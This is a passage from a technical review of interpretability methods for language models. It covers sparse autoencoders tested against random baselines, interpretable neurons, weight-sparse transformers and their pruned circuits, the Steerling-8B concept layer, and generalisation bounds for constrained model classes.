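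In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as seems to be true of language. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A large dictionary offers many ways to approximate the same point, and missing a feature that appears once in 100,000 data points adds very little to the average error. Missing rare features matters for safety work because a concept such as making a bioweapon is rare in ordinary text.

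How well these results apply to a real model depends on how closely the artificial data resemble it. In the artificial data, features are random directions and occur independently of one another. Related concepts in a language model may be easier or harder to find. The experiment does show that a dictionary can reconstruct the data well and still contain the wrong features.

### Comparing trained dictionaries with partly random ones

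For real models, Korznikov and colleagues limited what the autoencoder could learn. One version kept its dictionary directions at their random starting values and learned only when to activate them. Another learned the dictionary but kept the encoder weights random. A third, called soft-frozen, could adjust its dictionary directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

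They trained these on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and got similar results on other layers and on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the main scores; higher is better.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| A language model can describe when entries activate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single entries match known concepts, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
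| Entries support precise edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A score of 0.90 looks much less impressive when a dictionary that training could hardly change scores 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests may be necessary but is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

The frozen dictionaries were only partly random, though. A soft-frozen direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still contain a learned component of length 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any useful direction is nearly at right angles to that start, so the soft-frozen entry can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the useful direction, far higher than a random entry would typically reach. The versions with completely frozen directions still learned when to activate each one, and a well-chosen activation pattern may be what makes an entry easy to describe.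 The comparison casts serious doubt on the tests, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues randomized the whole language model, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image classifiers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled entry, then judged whether highlighted words in new passages activated that entry.

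For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The test still worked at a basic level, because scores were close to chance in a control where each token had a new random code every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random weights was wider for small models, which agrees with earlier work on a one-layer transformer.

A random network can get a good score because it still turns the same word into similar activations. An entry that responds only to "bank" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about banks. Heap and colleagues accept that such a description may be a faithful account of the simple thing a random network does. But a good score is not evidence of learned computation.

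They found a better way to tell the networks apart, which was to measure how varied the tokens that activate each entry are, using entropy. An entry that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as one would expect if late layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models it stayed lower. High entropy does not prove that an entry is abstract, since the eight tokens could be unrelated words, but the comparison with a random model takes little compute and is worth making.

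### The case for sparse autoencoders

Despite these failures, an autoencoder can still suggest concepts that nobody thought to put on a list, which a concept bottleneck cannot do. If an analyst then checks an entry by changing it and measuring the effect, the inflated average score of the other 70,000 entries matters little. The failures are more serious for someone who wants to certify that a model has no feature for deception, because the dictionary is likely to miss a rare feature.

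Sparse autoencoders also have practical uses. Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, lists an October 2025 project with the Japanese firm Rakuten that put classifiers built on them into production to detect personal data. Developers can test such a classifier directly against labelled examples, whether or not the autoencoder's entries are the model's true features.

Autoencoders also work at points in the model that have no neurons, such as the residual stream. The residual stream has no activation function of its own, and each of its numbers is a sum of what many layers have added. There is little reason to expect one number to have one meaning, so some method has to find directions that are easier to interpret.

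### Do neurons need a dictionary at all?

The argument for using a dictionary in the MLP layers depends on neurons being hard to understand, which several studies from 2026 dispute. Arora and colleagues used neurons to trace circuits, the sets of connected parts that produce a particular answer, and found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In *Literature Review*, jeybird248 attributes this result to two choices: using a better method to estimate which neurons affect an answer, and measuring each neuron's activation instead of the MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. The second choice fits Godfrey and colleagues' finding that ReLU makes a layer's own units special only where the activation function acts.

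Cammarata goes further in an October 2026 essay, estimating that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one side of a neuron, either its strong positive or its strong negative activations. Counting the sides separately raises the share with one main job, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clear poles.

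In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that this 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% that Cammarata found interpretable in 2023. The two figures come from different models and use different standards. Hindustan Times puts the share at about 70% in the re-examination of GPT-2 XL, the same model as in 2023. Better tools, a looser definition, or both must therefore account for that increase. Cammarata says that the share varies with how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing, and advises against treating it as precise.

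### Related meanings or arbitrary mixtures

The more important dispute is about why one neuron has several meanings. If superposition is the cause, one meaning gives no clue to the others. Cammarata thinks most cases come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends from one meaning to a neighbouring one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

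Cammarata withdraws the best-known evidence for superposition, the car signal that *Zoom In* described as spread over dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the small networks should have combined unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car.

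This evidence is strongest for image models. For language models the argument relies more on examples, and a determined analyst can often find some link between two meanings after the fact. One neuron in a large language model responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed "pr" in both. The link is real, but few people would have guessed it from the raw text, so a neuron can have one meaning and still be hard to interpret.

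*NeuronScope* (2026) describes many neurons as responding to several unrelated patterns and warns that forcing one description on such a neuron gives vague generalisations. "Pointed things" and "pr" avoid this problem because, unlike "various technical text", they are specific enough for a reader to tell what should and shouldn't activate the neuron.

### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

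A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements on a newer Qwen model rather than examples. For each piece of text, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. An analyst explaining a given answer can therefore ignore most neurons with only a modest increase in loss. The set of neurons changes with the text, so the result does not mean that 92% of them are useless.

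The remaining 7.8% is still a lot to read. If the same share applied to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers, it would leave about 500 neurons per layer for each token. That is more than the 80 to 320 entries Korznikov and colleagues allowed, though Arora and colleagues' result suggests that a particular answer can depend on far fewer neurons.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using a description, a separate model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even "places in America" would do well as a description of a Colorado neuron. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a better test. Madsen and colleagues included names from similar concepts in their human ratings for the same reason.

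A vague description is less likely to pass the next test. The researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then put in activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test comes close to the agreement condition, because the description has to be good enough to predict how active the neuron is at each word, and mistakes affect what the model does. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

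Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions. They found that descriptions were most accurate for the strongest activations. Cammarata is one of the study's five authors, all at Goodfire, so the two works are not independent evidence.

### What a neuron adds to the answer

A neuron in an MLP layer has one fixed output direction, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them.

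One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of the word "John", which is the right answer to the second question and begins the name of the program John the Ripper. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automatic description based on those inputs doesn't mention John.

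Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't include cases where a neuron contributed one concept in one text and a different one in another. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons across a model.

Their third finding was that the neurons an analyst must change to make a model get a fact wrong generally represent concepts related to that fact. There are usually many such neurons, which had been another argument against studying neurons one at a time. An analyst can interpret them individually but has to find many of them.

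### If ordinary neurons are already mostly clear

Sparse autoencoders should then have to outperform neurons on the same task to justify training them. Neurons need no second network and leave no reconstruction error. They are also the parts the model computes with, so a description of one already satisfies nativeness. Each autoencoder in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, for a single layer of a small model. Ready-made information about neurons is also becoming easier to find. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for looking up the parts of language models, announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

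Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. For detection, a trained classifier is therefore still the better choice when labelled examples are plentiful, but neurons are a good first choice when there are no labels.

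Researchers would still need some second networks even if neurons were easy to interpret. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. In his view, MLP layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but the residual stream and attention call for other methods. Some researchers go further and train a separate sparse model, which they connect to an ordinary one with "bridges". This approach belongs with the methods for training interpretable language models.

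A readable neuron is also only a small part of an explanation. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. The measurements by Tigges and colleagues weaken his first objection, but the second still holds, because an analyst can know what each of 500 active neurons detects without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

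In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to both Goodfire works that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail on the unusual prompts that bring out such behaviour. Similarly, a weak activation that hardly affects the average loss could still determine the model's output in a rare but important case. A safety audit should therefore test descriptions on prompts chosen to provoke the harmful behaviour, and separately measure the effect of setting the weak activations to zero on those prompts.

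The same findings change the comparison for image networks, because Zhang and colleagues measured the explainer's gains against AlexNet and three VGG networks, whose filters were often mixed. If newer architectures have much clearer filters, an explainer for a modern classifier has fewer mixed filters to separate, while its copy may still lose as much accuracy as before. It would be worth running the same location and overlap scores on the performer's own filters before building an explainer.

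## Training a language model to be interpretable

After ordinary training, a language model's neurons may or may not be easy for an analyst to interpret. A developer who controls the training can try to make the model's parts clearer. Anthropic tried this in 2022 with a new activation function, OpenAI tried it in 2025 by setting nearly all of a model's weights to zero, and Guide Labs tried it in 2026 with a layer of labelled concepts just before the output.

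### An activation function that makes neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with one they called SoLU, short for softmax linear unit. An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately, but SoLU makes each neuron's output depend on the others in its layer:

output of neuron i = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (sum of exp(xⱼ) over all neurons in the layer).

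In a layer of eight neurons, a feature stored in one neuron at strength 4 comes out at about 3.5. If the feature is instead spread over four neurons at strength 2 each, the input vector has the same length, but each neuron outputs only 0.44 and the output vector's length is about 0.9. Spreading a feature loses most of its signal, which pushes training toward storing it in a single neuron.

The share of neurons with a clear interpretation rose from 35% to 60%, and the models predicted text as well as ordinary ones. SoLU alone had made them worse, so Elhage and colleagues added a normalisation layer straight after it, which rescales the outputs to a standard size. In the example, the concentrated feature and the spread one leave that layer with the same length. A model could therefore pass a spread feature through SoLU as a pattern of weak activations and have the normalisation layer restore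 it. Someone who judges neurons by their strongest activations would miss it. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility, and it means some features may have become harder to find while others became easier.

By 2023 Anthropic's researchers no longer thought sparse architectures were enough to give each neuron a single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues argued that neurons can have several meanings even if the architecture makes superposition impossible, for instance by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The cause is the ordinary training loss, which penalises a confident wrong prediction far more than a hedged one.

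In an invented example, two rare contexts each make up 1% of a text. The next word is always "whom" in the first and always "thereof" in the second, and the model has only one neuron available for both. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model predicts "whom" perfectly. In the second context it has only its general guess, which gives "thereof" a probability of about 1 in 99, for a loss of 6.6 bits. If the neuron responds to both contexts, the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit in each context. Sharing the neuron cuts the combined loss from 6.6 bits to 2, so training favours a neuron that responds to both contexts.

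### Setting almost every weight to zero

SoLU limits how many neurons are strongly active together. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limit the connections between neurons. Every MLP neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections the model needs for other things.

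The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code. Each training step starts with an ordinary update to all the weights. The algorithm then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a row of four weights is 0.80, −0.35, 0.10 and −0.02 after an update. If the algorithm keeps two of them, the row becomes 0.80, −0.35, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the next update also applies to it and may make it large enough to keep.

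Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually reduces the number allowed to be nonzero over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. The one part they leave dense is a table of how often each token follows every other token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store these simple statistics.

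### Finding the circuit for a task

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. This part consists of nodes (single neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) and edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes.

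The search, called pruning, gives every node an adjustable number. A node stays in the circuit if its number is positive. Otherwise the researchers freeze it at its average activation, so that it no longer carries information about the particular text. A second round of training adjusts these numbers to lower

task loss + k × number of nodes kept,

while the model's own weights stay fixed. The standard target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

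At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Freezing only the circuit's nodes made performance on the task collapse, so the model depends on them.

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It involves an attention head, which computes a key, a value and a query for each token and copies values mainly from earlier tokens whose keys match the current token's query. The circuit works in two steps:

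1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron gives a positive signal for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query hardly varies, so it always looks back to the opening mark. It copies the type of that mark to the current position, where a positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

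The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning throughout the training data, but others don't. Interpreting a circuit took about a day of a researcher's work, even for tasks chosen because they looked simple.

### Using a circuit to predict a mistake

A second circuit detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another, which determines how many brackets should close it. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another applies a threshold to the average.

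If that description is right, the model should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model treats the list as nested. When the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should close it as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues found this mistake in the unpruned model. They could also cause the reverse mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

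This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than the circuit's small size, because the researchers used the explanation to predict behaviour that the task did not include. However, the circuit was harder to trace. Its 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified description leaves out components with 1,217 more.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

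Drori then tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsensical task, in which the "right" next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The larger size of the nonsensical circuit is mildly reassuring, but the algorithm had still produced a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

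Nodes can also change meaning when the rest of the model is pruned away. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned model.

The clearest failure came from sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned with sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the first person's gender or from the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model got 81% right, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences. These circuits were small, easy to read and accurate on the sentences used for pruning, but they used the wrong rule.

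Drori blames the pruning, not sparse training itself. These experiments also set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's method of freezing them at their averages. Drori now suspects that using averages would have produced more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have had around 100 nodes. A reply to the post suggests another cause, which is that two removed nodes may both matter but have opposite effects, so removing them together appears harmless. Removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes would reveal this. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter pruning method, the 16-fold figure shows only how small a working circuit can be, and the model's actual mechanism may be larger.

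### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when a single weight matters, without using pruning. They set one weight to zero, run the model over a body of text and record where its predictions change most. A language model then proposes conditions that describe those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*", and writes them as short pieces of code.

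To score a condition, they restore the weight only where the condition holds and see how much of the damage this repairs:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

They also compute recovery with the weight restored only where the condition does not hold, and call this the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. Suppose removing a weight adds 0.0010 to the loss. Restoring it where the condition holds leaves 0.0001 of that increase, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is therefore 0.8, and the weight passes. The condition must also hold for no more than half of the tokens, because otherwise a condition that always holds would score well.

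| Model | Passed on one new body of text | Passed reliably over ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights in the MLP layers. (The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match either column.) Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and a training text. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable description from 1.5% to 9.6% in that pair. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description.

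Some of these failures may come from the method. The conditions rarely depend on tokens more than two or three positions away, so they can't express "inside an open string", and a weight with that role would fail. Passing also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge both limits.

### What weight sparsity costs

With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, so larger models allow a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits bigger.

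Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model takes a day to train, its sparse equivalent would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware. The 16-fold comparison is between models with equal pretraining loss, so it doesn't account for this extra computation.

Better software could make sparse models faster to train, but not as fast as dense ones. AI processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered nonzero weights in a sparse model don't form such blocks. One widely used processor performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will train a leading model this way. In *the difference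 between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the approach makes the circuits so clean.

The advantage over an ordinary model may also be smaller than it looked in 2025, since Arora and colleagues found that dense models' neurons are already sparse. They used different tasks and a different way of finding circuits, so their result doesn't contradict the 16-fold figure, but it makes the dense alternative more attractive.

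### Bridges to a dense model

Even if a sparse model can't replace the dense model people use, it might still help explain that model. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with bridges, one before each attention or MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

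Even if a bridge translates accurately between two models at one layer, the models can reach their answers differently afterwards. Training therefore also uses hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. The hybrid's predictions must match the dense model's. Ideally, every mixture of the two models' blocks would work. A four-layer model has eight blocks and so 256 possible mixtures, but training covers only those with a single crossing.

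The first experiments used four-layer models. Gao and colleagues found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second task, they edited a channel that marks lines of code ending in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

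The edits show that the two models represent these features in matching ways, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit, so bridges have the same weakness as other explanations from a second network. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on text about one behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

### Splitting each score into concepts

Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, keeps its weights dense and adds a concept layer at the end. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Training on hidden tokens also helps with explanations, because an analyst can hide a word to see how much it mattered without giving the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

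Just before the output, the model has a list of numbers h for each token. Madsen and colleagues split it into three:

h = known part + unknown part + residual.

To compute the known part, the model estimates the probability of each concept in its library, multiplies each concept's learned direction by that probability, and adds up the results. The unknown part works the same way, but with three times as many concepts, which have no labels. It is trained to reproduce whatever remains of h after subtracting the known concepts labeled as present. The residual is the remainder of h after subtracting both parts. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token.

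The output step multiplies h by a list of weights w for each possible word, so the word's score splits in the same way:

score = known part · w + unknown part · w + residual · w.

As a made-up example, let h be (3, 1) and let w for the word "goal" be (1, 0.4). The concept "sports" contributes (1.8, 0) to h, the unknown concepts (1, 0.5) and the residual (0.2, 0.5). Their parts of the score are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.4, which add up to 3.4, the same score h gives without the split.

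The concept layer therefore doesn't change the scores when the residual is included, and the constraint affects the model only through training. Removing "sports" lowers the score by 1.8 only if the residual stays at its old value, because recalculating the residual would add the 1.8 back.

Several parts of the training keep the residual small and the concepts meaningful. Training randomly blanks out part of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. A separate loss trains the known concepts to match their labels, and another penalizes the unknown part for duplicating the known concepts. To limit leakage, training starts with the true labels in place of the model's own concept estimates and phases the labels out later.

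The labels apply to passages and not to single words. The loss therefore asks only whether a concept appears somewhere in the passage:

probability for the passage = 1 − product of (1 − probability for each token).

If three tokens each have a 0.5 probability of expressing a concept, and they are treated as independent, the probability that at least one expresses it is 0.875. Training can raise this combined probability without determining which token expressed the concept, so an explanation of a whole passage is more reliable than an explanation of a single token.

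### What the paired runs show

Madsen and colleagues claim that this design raises the loss by a small amount that stays constant with scale. Their evidence comes from the paired small models, which are either left-to-right or diffusion models, with or without the concept layer. Within each of these four families, the researchers trained four to six model sizes at each of four levels of computation. They then took the lowest loss achievable at each level with the best model size, and fitted a curve through the four results.

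| Family | Exponent of loss against computation | Fitted floor | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Left-to-right, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

The exponent shows how fast the loss falls. The floor is the loss that models would approach with unlimited size and data. It comes from a second fit to all the models in a family. Losses are in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits, and are comparable only between models of the same type.

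The small difference is in the scaling exponents, so its effect compounds as computation increases. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 13% for the ordinary left-to-right model and 15% for the version with concepts. If these rates held indefinitely, the interpretable models would eventually reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones.

Madsen and colleagues don't claim that, and they give a good reason for doubting the slope. The concept library takes up most of the smallest models, giving them an artificial handicap that fades with scale. But as that handicap quickly fades, it could mask a penalty for interpretability that slowly grows, so a growing penalty is hard to rule out. With four levels of computation, and floors as uncertain as those in the table, the runs can't separate the two effects. They are evidence against a penalty that grows quickly.

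The next test was to predict the loss of the full model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The curve predicted 2.61, and the measured loss was 2.72. The gap of 0.11 means the model gives the correct words about 10% less probability than predicted. This is a decent forecast for such a long extrapolation, and a simpler straight-line fit missed by 0.47.

This forecast, though, predicts an interpretable model's performance from smaller interpretable models, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. Measuring that would require a comparison with an ordinary diffusion model of the same size, trained on the same data. At 8 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with its own forecast and with other developers' models, but not with such a model. The curve for ordinary diffusion models can't replace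 that comparison, because the interval for its floor runs from well below 2.72 to above it. An ordinary model could therefore be much better than Steerling-8B or slightly worse.

In a smaller experiment with models of about 1 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues removed the residual, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. Performance dropped so much that they put it back. The constraint therefore does little harm to performance largely because the residual lets part of the signal bypass the concepts.

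### How much the named concepts explain

Steerling-8B's coverage of 0.876 includes the unknown concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't report a separate share for the known ones in the trained model. At most 32 of the 160 concepts active for a token have names, and those 32 could account for most of the score or very little of it.

The formula can also overstate how much of a score the concepts account for, because it adds absolute values. Suppose the known concepts contribute 5 to a score, the unknown ones −4 and the residual 1. Coverage is 9 out of 10, or 0.9, but the score is 2, and half of it comes from the residual.

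Coverage rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during pretraining, but other measures worsened in the same run. A language model rated how well each concept's most favoured words matched its name, and the average rating peaked near 4 out of 5 in the first third of training before settling at 3.73. The overlap between the known and unknown parts rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues blame a schedule that hid too many words late in training, together with the falling use of true labels. Training on a further 150 billion tokens with a gentler schedule reduced the overlap from 1.91 to 1.55 and raised the average rating slightly, to 3.77.

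They also conclude that interpretability improves with scale, and all four of their measures did improve with computation among the small models. The forecasts for the large model are less convincing. A curve based on computation alone predicted an overlap of 2.16, so the measured 1.55 looked better than expected. But a second curve, which treats model size and amount of data separately and fits the small models much better, predicted 0.62, and the measured overlap was two and a half times that.

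Adding a concept's direction to the model's activations is a more direct test of whether the model uses the concept. The researchers did this and had a language model score the resulting text, from 0 to 2, for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. After pretraining, the combined score was 1.02. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored higher, at 1.16. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions.

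The model had not been trained on such pushes, so they failed the validity condition. Having a named variable inside the model was therefore not enough to control it. Madsen and colleagues then added four short phases of training on how to respond to pushes, and the score reached 1.15, about level with the earlier result for prompting. In a matched pair of shorter runs, adding these phases left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

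### Comparison with other developers' models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They report that its average score on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics is within about 10% of theirs.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction tuning, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
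| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores 6 points, or about 11%, below the six other base models' average of 57.8. But that average includes two much weaker models, and Steerling-8B trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. LLaDA, the other diffusion model, is 10 points ahead.

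The gap is much wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling-8B scores 33.6, which is 26% below the other five models' average of 45.4. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so "within 10%" gives too favourable an impression.

These comparisons don't isolate how much interpretability lowers performance, because the other models also differ in computation and data. Data alone can make a large difference. Steerling-8B's pretraining text contained little mathematics or code, and the model scored 14% on a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the extra 150 billion tokens, which included more of both, raised that score to 44% and increased the average over seven tests by about 10 points. The researchers tightened the interpretability constraints at the same time, yet the 10-point gain was still larger than the 6-point gap between Steerling-8B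 and the average of the other base models.

Training an ordinary model to match Steerling-8B would settle the question, but it would take a lot of compute, since pretraining Steerling-8B occupied 320 processors for three weeks. A smaller experiment would train several pairs of models, one interpretable and one ordinary, at 1 to 3 billion parameters, with more than one random seed each. At those sizes the concept library no longer takes up too much of the model, so a performance gap that widened from one size to the next would be good evidence that interpretability reduces performance more in larger models.

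## Working out the cost and choosing a method

Nobody has trained a standard model that otherwise matches Steerling-8B, so we don't know how much training for interpretability changes a large language model's performance. We can't calculate the size of the effect from learning theory, but the theory does show when to expect a loss and when a gain is possible.

### Why a constraint can improve accuracy

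In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat interpretability as a limit on the search for a model, without defining it. Let H be the set of models that training could return, and H_I the subset that people judge readable. Because H_I is a subset of H, its lowest training error can at best equal the lowest in H.

Test error can behave differently, because a large class of models gives training more chances to find one that fits the examples by luck. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its training and test errors differ by more than ε on n examples is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²), a result called Hoeffding's inequality. With |H| models, the chance that at least one of them differs by that much is at most |H| times larger. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives

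gap = √( ln(2|H| / δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no model in the class has a test error further than this from its training error.

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is about 0.094 for a class of a million models and about 0.073 for a class of a thousand. The smaller class therefore has the better guarantee if restricting the search to it raises the training error by less than 2.1 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, both gaps are ten times smaller, and the increase must be below about 0.2 points. A constraint can therefore help most when data are scarce. This is consistent with the knee X-ray result, where the bottleneck model needed only a quarter of the data.

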